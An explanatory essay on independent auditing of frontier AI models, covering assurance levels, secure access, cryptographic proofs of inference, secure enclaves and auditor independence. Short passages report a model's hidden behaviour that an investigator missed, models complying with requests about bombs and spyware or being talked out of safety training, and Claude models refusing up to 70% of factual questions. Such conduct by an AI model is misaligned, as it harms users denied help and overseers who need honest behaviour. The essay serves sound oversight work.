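An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of API tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor might conclude that records of computing use rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. A very sceptical reader could still doubt this, because the auditor assumes that the monitoring works. AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat. The paper borrows this standard from arms control and suggests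 that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. The paper's very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

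The levels help readers see what an auditor assumed, but they are less useful for predicting what the auditor will find. The investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments missed a hidden behaviour despite having activations that pointed to it, and an AAL-3 auditor could do the same. Several people who wrote the paper that sets out the levels work for organisations that evaluate models or promote audits, so they have an interest in demand for such work.

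### Theft, trade secrets and privacy

A model's weights are stored as a file, and a company can't take back a leaked copy. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and someone published the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this case in examining the risks of such access. The study, written for the British defence and security institute RUSI, drew on 39 experts and had support from Google.

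A rival can also benefit from knowing how a company trained its model, even without obtaining the weights. Attackers can also target an outside evaluator's login. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft and used them to extract large amounts of data from Salesloft's customers. Hurel and colleagues also warn about accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends.

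Training data and logs can contain personal information that the law prevents a company from sharing. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that export controls may also bar foreign auditors from seeing some material, and that an auditor that works for several AI companies could carry secrets from one to another.

These risks are real, but most of the examples did not involve auditors, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats remain hypothetical. Restricting auditors to black-box access would not remove the danger, because someone can copy a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models, using huge numbers of queries.

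Some developers have also argued that auditors don't need to look inside. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The fairness results from Goyal and colleagues give it some support, but "always" is too strong, because their probe could not detect substituted answers at all from the predictions.

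Most proposals for secure access let auditors examine a model without taking a copy. In what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor sends a program to the laboratory's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. The auditor can first develop the program on a mock model. The laboratory must still check what it returns, because someone could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for the laboratory to object to requests and for disputes to be settled. The lie-detection results suggest one possible compromise, in which the laboratory shares a single layer and keeps the others mostly secret.

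An auditor who needs more freedom can work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, a small group that sees confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. The paper adds that the company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then prepare its next model for them.

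Contracts can add penalties for leaks, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues observe that a company's own employees may be the greater danger to its trade secrets, because rivals regularly recruit them. Hurel and colleagues recommend matching safeguards to access, so that an evaluator gets only what a test requires and only for as long as the test lasts. This would also protect patients. An auditor checking R1 has to compare messages with medical records, but can do so on the hospital's premises and take away only a count of the leaks.

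Remote access protects the laboratory better than it protects the auditor. If the laboratory's server reports that a probe found no sign of lying, the auditor has to trust that the server ran the probe, and ran it on the same model that answers a hospital's patients.

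## Proving facts about a system without revealing it

An auditor does not have to trust a laboratory's server if the laboratory can prove what the server computed. Cryptographers have long had ways to prove the result of a calculation without revealing its private inputs. For an AI model, these inputs are the weights and sometimes the training data. Hurel and colleagues report that developers restrict access to both partly out of security concerns. Until recently, such proofs were practical only for tiny models.

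### Committing to one set of weights

The laboratory first has to fix which model the proof is about. It feeds the weights, together with a long random number, into a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint:

c = H(W, r)

Here W stands for the weights, r for the random number and H for the hash function. The laboratory publishes c, which cryptographers call a commitment, and keeps W and r secret. Nobody can work out the weights from c. The laboratory has no practical way to find different weights that produce the same c, so it can't commit to one model and later claim that it meant another.

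Many systems build the commitment as a Merkle tree. The laboratory cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains. It can then show that a block belongs to the committed model by revealing the block and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. With a million blocks, this proof requires 20 fingerprints.

### From a commitment to a proof

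Suppose the auditor sends the input x and receives the reply y. The laboratory now has to prove this statement:

I know W and r such that c = H(W, r) and f(W, x) = y.

The function f is the model's calculation. A zero-knowledge proof of the statement has three properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines for model certification. Completeness means that an honest laboratory can always convince the verifier. Knowledge soundness means that a laboratory that convinces the verifier must have such weights, except for a negligible chance of error. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

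To make checking cheaper than repeating the calculation, the laboratory writes each step as an equation and combines the equations into a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If a false calculation gives a polynomial of degree 1,000 that differs from the correct one, and the verifier compares the two at a random point out of two billion, the chance of missing the difference is at most:

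1,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 1 in 2 million

A single wrong step therefore shows up at almost every point the verifier might check. Real systems choose points from much larger sets and combine many such checks.

The laboratory must not know the random point before it commits to its polynomial, or it could prepare a false polynomial that passes the check at that point. The verifier can send the point after the commitment, or the laboratory can calculate it by hashing everything it has committed to so far. Hashing lets anyone check the finished proof without contacting the laboratory. To keep the weights secret, the laboratory also mixes in random numbers that mask the values it reveals without affecting the checks.

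### Proving a test score, or the training itself

Proofs about single replies can be combined to verify the result of a whole test. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) had the developer run a model on a public set of questions, prove each answer and attach the same fingerprint of the weights to every proof. Anyone can then check the proofs and calculate the score.

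The simplest certificate is a bundle of all these proofs. It reveals the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. But it lets an auditor look for problems that the developer did not mention, such as a face-recognition system's poor results for women or people with darker skin, which a high average accuracy can hide. The developer can instead share only a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and give a certain score. This hides the answers, but the auditor can then check only the score.

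Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, included the training in the proof. The developer commits to each training example, uses public random numbers to set their order in training, and proves every update to the weights. Afterwards, an auditor can propose any function of the data and weights. The developer calculates it in private, then publishes the result with a proof that the calculation used the committed data and the trained weights.

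One such audit checked whether a collection of 1,020 flower photographs contained images similar to a copyright holder's work, and cost $108. Calculating statistics about demographic groups cost the same. An audit that trained a film-recommendation model twice to see what a change in its inputs would do cost $8,456. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

A proof of training would make it harder for a developer to plant a flaw by altering the weights after training, but a developer that put harmful examples into the data before committing to it would still get a valid proof. The method also reveals the model's architecture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues present it as an audit without a trusted third party, but someone still has to choose the audit function F and decide what result is acceptable.

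The hospital could use the method for R3 without applying it to a language model. It would commit to its waiting-time records and prove that the gap between two ethnic groups is below 2 percentage points, without showing the auditor any patient's file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes FairProof, a system that certifies a model's fairness in an average of 1.17 minutes per query. But the hospital needs the proof about waits, because R3 also covers delays that arise outside the model. Neither proof would reveal falsified records, so the auditor should still phone some patients.

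### What proofs cost for large models

Proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had about 250,000 weights. Proving one inference, which produces a single token, took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte file.

Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, a system from 2024, to prove an inference by a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a proof for a sequence of this length cost about 6.4 cents. A single processor core could check that proof in 19 seconds, and the chance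 that a false proof would pass was about 1 in 10³¹.

However, each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. If the hospital received one for each of its 10,000 weekly conversations, it could reconstruct the laboratory's model within two weeks. Sable therefore suits auditors of open models, whose weights are already public.

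FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it can prove inference by Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token. It processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU, but by default each proof covers only the one token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choice of words, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

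Most of these figures come from the people who built the systems, and Solberg works for a company in this field. In a small independent check, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran a proof for a model with 270 million weights on ordinary processors and reached 89% of the reported speed.

Rounding is another obstacle. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can change with the number of requests a server handles together. A tiny difference may change one word of a reply and therefore all the words after it. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by proving a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same next token as the usual Qwen2.5-32B at only 86.3% of positions. Different words are not necessarily worse answers, and for two newer Qwen models the whole-number versions scored at most 1.6 percentage points lower on a broad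 knowledge test. But the auditor has to test the whole-number version and the hospital has to use it with patients, because the proof covers only that version.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes to leave the ordinary server unchanged and prove only a random sample of its work. Despite the name, this is an independent researcher's project. The provider commits to a record of the calculation, and each sampled step has to be correct to within normal rounding error. If at least half the work is false, each check misses it with a probability of at most one half. A provider could also make new versions of the record in private until a lucky sample came up. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts, so 105 checks leave this chance of successful fraud:

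2⁶⁴ × (1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about 1 in 2 trillion

The design uses three sets of 105 checks to cover different parts of the work. Its weakness is the threshold, since a provider that skips just under half of the computation, or replaces just under half of the tokens, may pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 checks instead of 315, so proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Song lists a full proof of secrecy for that version as an open problem.

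### Protected hardware

A laboratory can avoid most of this overhead by running the model in a protected area of a chip, often called a secure enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. In a process called remote attestation, the chip uses a secret key from its maker to sign a statement about the program it has loaded. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with that of the program both sides agreed to run.

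*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes using such hardware when the laboratory wants to hide its model and the auditor its test. Both sides first inspect a program that will run the test and release only the score. Once the chip has attested that it loaded this program, the laboratory sends it the encrypted weights and the auditor the encrypted questions. The chip then signs the score together with the fingerprints of the program, the model and the test.

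With an enclave, the auditor can keep its test questions secret and use them again next year. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof does not allow this, because the laboratory has to know the questions to prove its answers, and it could train its next model on them.

This approach requires trust in the hardware. According to Song, that means trusting the chip maker's keys, the chip's built-in software and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that suppliers may be untrustworthy, which matters most when rival governments check each other. A hospital probably has little reason to suspect that the laboratory and its chip maker are conspiring. Physical attacks are a more realistic concern, because the laboratory or its cloud provider has the machine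 in its own building.

Developers have their own reasons to adopt these tools. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents them as a way to protect the company's weights and its users' data. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic has also committed to a prototype that signs outputs so others can attribute them to particular weights.

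A third option is to repeat part of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes recording the data that passes between machines and committing to the records. Verifiers would then choose some of the records at random and rerun the calculations at a site with no outside connection. MIRI tentatively prefers this to zero-knowledge proofs, but would switch if the proofs matured enough. The site needs a copy of the model, so the laboratory has to trust the site's security.

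| Route | Cost and speed | What the verifier must trust | What the laboratory risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole calculation | For FlashProve, 71 to 93 times the GPU time needed to process the input, according to Song | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Little, if the proof is sound, though some methods reveal the architecture |
| Full proof without zero knowledge | For Sable, 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the model | The same | The weights, after about 19,000 proofs |
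| Proof of a random sample | Depends on the number of checks | The same, and that any cheating below the threshold is harmless | Little, if the secrecy proof can be completed |
| Protected hardware | Much cheaper than a full proof, but needs suitable chips | The chip maker, and whoever can reach the machine | Its weights, if someone breaks the enclave |
| Repeating sampled work | The ordinary cost of the sampled work, plus a secure site | The recording equipment and the people who run the site | Its weights, if the site leaks |

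*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the evidence must convince people who don't trust anyone's hardware. It prefers sampling for a constant stream of requests, and enclaves when people are willing to trust the hardware. This division seems right for the hospital too, which could demand full proofs for the audit and a few live replies, and rely on attestation for the rest.

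### When checking takes less data than learning

All these methods can prove how accurate a model was on a test. A buyer may also want to know whether a much better model was possible. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) studies how much data a verifier needs to check this with help from a developer it doesn't trust.

Suppose a vendor's tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and marks everyone with at least 50 as urgent. The vendor points out two groups:

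- 10% of patients are urgent but score below 50.
- 10% of patients are not urgent but score 50 or more.

The tool therefore misjudges 20% of patients. A higher cut-off would still miss everyone in the first group, and a lower one would still wrongly mark everyone in the second, so every cut-off misjudges at least 10%. The hospital can tell that the tool makes at most twice as many errors as the best cut-off would, without searching for that cut-off. It only has to estimate the size of the two groups from a sample of its own patients.

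Checking cut-offs takes fewer patients than learning them when there are many, such as one for each of d clinics. A single cut-off would be easy to find anyway. The number of patients needed to learn good cut-offs grows in proportion to d, but the number needed to check them grows only roughly with √d. With 100 times as many clinics, the hospital would need 100 times as many patients to find the cut-offs itself, but only about 10 times as many to check the vendor's claim.

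Goldwasser and her co-authors also found a broad class of problems in which the developer must choose which cases to ask about but the verifier needs only random examples. For another class, checking takes almost as many examples as learning. These results are for precisely defined mathematical problems, and a similar saving may not be possible for a language model. The verifier also needs correct examples of its own, because a developer that supplied them all could make a bad model look good.

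### Certifying the hospital's agent

Suppose the laboratory has a practical proof system for its closed model. The hospital could then connect the audit to live conversations as follows:

1. The laboratory commits to the weights, and the vendor commits to the prompt, the list of tools and the settings.
2. The auditor writes the test conversations only after both have committed, so that nobody can adapt the agent to them.
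3. The agent answers, and the laboratory proves that the committed model produced each reply from the full input, including the vendor's prompt.
4. The auditor checks the proofs, judges the replies against R1 and R4a to R4d, and issues a certificate that names both commitments.
5. After launch, the laboratory commits to every reply as it sends it. The auditor later picks some at random and demands proofs.

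At Sable's price, proving 3,000 test conversations of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $190 and take one GPU a little over three days. A system that hides the weights could cost more, and an agent that calls the model several times in a conversation would need several proofs.

Patients would not have to wait for the proofs. South and colleagues call this approach "predict, then prove", because the model answers immediately and the proof follows later. If the laboratory used a cheaper model for 10% of replies, 50 random challenges would include at least one of them with this probability:

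1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Such small shares are hard to detect with statistical tests of which model a provider serves, because those tests have to infer the swap from the wording. Here, the laboratory fails the challenge unless the certified model would have given exactly the same reply. The random numbers that help choose the words must also be fixed in advance. Otherwise, the laboratory could search for random numbers that make the certified model produce the cheaper model's reply. Sable derives the random numbers from a number that the customer supplies.

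The certificate also helps detect when a laboratory quietly replaces its model after the audit. New weights have a new fingerprint, so the next challenge fails. The hospital then has to pay for another audit or insist on the old model.

The laboratory has proved only that a particular calculation, with the committed weights and a particular input, gave a particular output. If the auditor's test contains no caller who pretends to be a patient's husband, the auditor learns nothing from 3,000 valid proofs about how the agent treats such callers. South and colleagues accept that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties, where governments might verify perfectly that a model scored below a limit and still not know whether the limit prevents the harm.

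A proof about the weights alone would also miss a change to the prompt. The vendor could add an instruction to keep early slots for private patients, and the same certified model would follow it. The vendor therefore has to commit to its prompt as well, which is why Song's design includes hidden prompts in the provider's commitment. The auditor has to read the prompt before certifying it, since a fingerprint shows only that the text has not changed.

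Tools are harder to cover. Suppose the vendor leaves the weights and the prompt alone but alters the calendar link to hide three free slots. The agent tells a patient that nothing is available, and the laboratory can still prove that the certified model gave the right reply to the information it received. Song explicitly says the system does not prove that tool outputs are true. The hospital could have its calendar sign each list of free slots, which would expose changes made on the way to the model, but not a receptionist's wrong entry.

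The vendor could also send some patients' messages to a different system that produces no proofs. Proofs about the certified agent would not reveal this, but the auditor could detect it by comparing the number of replies the laboratory committed to with the phone company's count of messages patients received.

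## What makes a verifier independent

Even with valid proofs, the hospital relies on the auditor to choose difficult tests and report bad results. The auditor has less reason to do either if the vendor pays its fee and could hire someone more lenient next year.

### The parts of independence

Engineers divide independence into parts because a verifier can have one without the others. Standard 1012 on verification and validation, from the professional engineering association IEEE (2004), distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. *Definition of IV&V*, from the Malaysian government agency Jabatan Digital Negara, likewise describes the verifying organisation as "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developer.

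Technical independence means that the verifier's staff did not help build the system and that they assess it themselves, using their own tools where possible. Managerial independence means that the verifier decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without pressure from the developer. Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control the verifier's budget, so it can't end an awkward investigation by cutting funding. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe independence as freedom from interference or restraint and call it the most misunderstood feature of this work.

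In AI, it helps to list separately who selects the verifier, who sets the scope and who controls publication, because a developer may give up one of these powers and keep another. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to test.

| Part | What it requires | How the hospital's auditor could lose it |
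|---|---|---|
| Technical | Its own staff, understanding and methods | It reuses the vendor's test conversations |
| Managerial | Its own decisions about staff and timetable | The vendor's project manager sets its deadlines |
| Financial | A budget the developer does not control | The vendor pays in instalments and can stop after a bad interim result |
| Selection | Someone other than the developer picks the verifier | The vendor interviews five auditors and hires the most lenient |
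| Scope | The verifier decides what to test | The contract excludes calls in any language but English |
| Publication | The verifier can report without approval | The vendor can delete findings |

A university team with its own research grant would be financially independent of the laboratory, but it would have little technical independence if it only ran the laboratory's own benchmark.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

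The best evidence on payment and selection comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires its most polluting industrial plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence over an inaccurate report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, and they randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

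- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

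Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of a proper one, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements. For soot and dust, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the independent readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

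The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result, and when the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

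Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. The researchers introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay would have done much without rechecks, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. With rechecks of 20%, an auditor who invents ten readings has only about an 11% chance that nobody repeats any of them:

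0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets, though they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is a good reason to distrust an AI audit when the vendor picks and pays the auditor, but the 80% figure should not be used to predict results for AI audits. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later by the same method, but AI evaluators often design their own tests, and the laboratory may have changed the model by the time anyone repeats them. Rechecking an AI audit would therefore require the laboratory to keep the tested version available and the auditor to save its transcripts.

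Dozens of audit firms in Gujarat competed for plants, mostly on price, while few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and their reputations matter more. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but say recent American history suggests those incentives aren't enough without a regulator. Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off. A developer has less reason to fix an AI system if nobody acts on an honest report about it.

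### Evaluators who take no fee

METR, a non-profit, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most obvious reason to please a developer. But a non-profit still needs access to models before their release, and the developer usually decides whom to invite. An evaluator that could lose its next invitation over a harsh report has a reason to be lenient, much like an auditor in Gujarat who wanted to keep a client.

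An evaluator is more vulnerable to pressure from a developer if it can do little without the developer's help. An evaluator that can run most of its tests on the public version would lose a few weeks if the developer stopped inviting it, while one whose work depends on internal logs or activations would lose nearly everything. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that the access an evaluator receives shapes its whole method. A developer can therefore narrow the scope of a test by limiting access, without asking the evaluator to leave anything out.

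*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, because without it outsiders may struggle to trust an evaluator's independence or results. For example, a laboratory that can read an evaluator's queries as they arrive will know about a leak the evaluator has found before the evaluator has confirmed it. The laboratory could then block the account or quietly repair only that fault.

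Evaluators have begun to agree on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1 in every assessment. If most evaluators adopt a common standard, a developer will find it harder to get an evaluator with lower demands. But the standard doesn't bind developers, and SecureBio still had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator in that position can refuse the work, which leaves the model with one fewer test, or do what it can and state the shortfall in its report.

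An independent organisation may also employ people who are not independent. Suppose the hospital auditor's lead tester owns $200,000 of shares in the laboratory. If a bad report lowered the share price by 2%, she would lose $4,000. If she hopes to work for the laboratory next year at twice her salary, she has far more to lose. A rule against owning shares is easy to write and places little burden on the auditor, but it doesn't address the larger conflict.

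The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 partly addresses the risk that auditors will go easy on a company that might hire them. Under the act, an American accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar waiting period for AI evaluators would make a quick reward for leniency less likely. It would also deprive a small field of some useful evaluators, because people who have worked in a laboratory know where problems tend to hide, and some would not become evaluators if they could not go back. A reasonable compromise would bar testers from owning shares in the companies they audit, make them report any job talks immediately and remove them from that company's audits while the talks last. Disclosure alone is weaker, because a reader who learns that a tester owns shares still can't tell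 how much they affected the report.

### When a rival does the testing

A competing developer has the skill to test a model and doesn't need the fee for testing it. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models so the tests could run.

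A company gains when a competitor looks bad, so its favourable findings about that competitor deserve more weight than its criticisms. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models slightly outperformed o3 when a user's request conflicted with the model's standing instructions.

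Anthropic's and OpenAI's criticisms of each other's models may be correct, but a neutral party should repeat the tests. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who wanted help with drugs, bombs or spyware. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, and that they were easier to talk out of their safety training than o3 and o4-mini.

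Rivals also share interests. Neither company would benefit if the public decided that all such models were dangerous, and each knew that the other was about to publish a report on it. They exchanged results before publication, which Anthropic says was meant to avoid major misunderstandings. That was sensible, but it also let each company object before anyone else saw the findings. Both reports still describe serious faults, so there is little sign that the companies protected each other. However, the models were already on sale, and a bad result for an unreleased model could harm its developer much more.

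The exercise was more technically independent than a developer's own tests, but less so than two separate sets of tests might suggest. Anthropic used a Claude model to hold thousands of simulated conversations and another to score them. The scoring model was usually not told which system it was judging, but it could still have given higher scores to answers in a familiar style. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had developed to exploit weaknesses in its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Anthropic had no access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning, so it left out the tests that needed it. Both companies warn against precise comparisons.

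### Why separate teams can miss the same fault

Auditors who work separately may still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this on programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which examined whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, as supporters of majority voting between versions had assumed.

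Students at two universities were told not to discuss the work while they wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers ran each program on the same million test cases and compared its output with that of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the least reliable succeeded on more than 99% of the cases.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 130 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. Two or more actually failed on 1,255, almost ten times as many. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from California failed on all of those cases too.

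About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

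The same reasoning applies to auditors. Let m be the chance that an auditor misses a particular fault. If m is the same for two auditors who work separately, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is:

average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

Suppose that 90% of the booking agent's faults are easy to find, and an auditor has a 5% chance of missing each one. The other 10% are hard to find, perhaps because they appear only in Polish, and an auditor has a 95% chance of missing each one. One auditor misses 14% of all faults on average. If every fault were equally hard to find, two auditors would both miss only 2%. Here they both miss about 9%. A third auditor with the same methods would reduce that only to 8.6%, but one who speaks Polish would help much more.

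Knight and Leveson studied short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, rather than auditors. They say that their result may not apply to other software, and that using several versions of a program can still improve reliability, though perhaps less than the theory predicts. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment is a reason to check whether two AI auditors' errors are independent before multiplying their error rates, but it gives no estimate of how often auditors miss the same fault.

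AI evaluators probably have more in common than those students did. They use the same public benchmarks, often use similar language models to grade answers, and sometimes learned their methods at the same companies. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures. Replacing one grading model with a similar one may not help much either. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply. An auditor could produce ten sets of tests the same way, but if one model wrote them all, they might all omit the same kind of caller.

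Common methods are also useful, because without them a buyer can't compare one auditor's results with another's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, wants internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. But if every auditor runs only the agreed tests, they will all miss whatever those tests leave out. The hospital could require a common set of tests and have each auditor spend half its time on its own methods. One might read the vendor's code while another phones patients.

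### Who could pay

The Gujarat experiment used a central fund so that no plant paid its own auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund for AI. Philanthropy has paid for many assessments so far, but the article argues that it is too unpredictable and too small. Under the proposal, the leading AI companies would pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

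Pooling payments means that no company's payment is tied to a particular report, but the companies could still influence the auditors together. They could vote to cut the budget after an expensive year or reject an evaluator that has embarrassed several of them. The Forum is also the developers' own industry body. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a proposal posted on an online forum, would limit this influence by keeping AI companies off evaluators' boards and ensuring that no evaluator depends on a single funder.

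A compulsory levy would protect the evaluators' budget better than a voluntary pool, because a company could not leave after a bad report. American listed companies already pay a fee to support the body that oversees their auditors. A levy of 0.01% of revenue on an AI company that earns $50 billion a year would raise $5 million, enough for several audits at the $1 million or more that *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for its second level of assurance. A levy needs a law, though, and whoever spends the money could favour evaluators with political connections. Smaller developers might also need an exemption. Companies could start a voluntary pool sooner, preferably with contributions fixed for several years and an outside board to choose the evaluators.

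### Access depends on trust

A verifier that the developer does not pay still depends on the developer for access, which is a harder problem to solve. Because model weights can be stolen, a developer has good reason to choose carefully who gets near them. Evaluators also work better when staff explain how the systems fit together, and staff explain more to people they trust. An evaluator who has spent two years earning that trust may hesitate to publish something that would end it. Critics are right that depending on goodwill makes an evaluator less independent, though developers are also right that giving strangers deep access is dangerous.

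Having an outside body assign auditors would help with both concerns. A laboratory could check the security of ten audit organisations in advance, and the outside body could then draw one at random for each audit. The laboratory would have to trust the whole group, but could no longer reward a lenient member with more work. It should be able to object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a rival. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's affairs, as they would here. The pool would have to be large enough for the draw to matter, and the laboratory must not be able to fill it with friendly auditors. If a state registers auditors, the names could come from its register.

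Rechecks would make leniency riskier for an auditor, even one the laboratory chose. Suppose the booking agent's auditor reports that the agent handled 99% of 3,000 test calls correctly, and a second team runs 1,000 calls of the same kind on the same version and finds 97%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. The auditor may have made an honest scoring mistake, but it would have to explain the difference. But the second team needs the same access as the auditor, so the laboratory has to trust more people. If the laboratory refuses, the second team could at least examine a random sample of the auditor's transcripts on the laboratory's premises.

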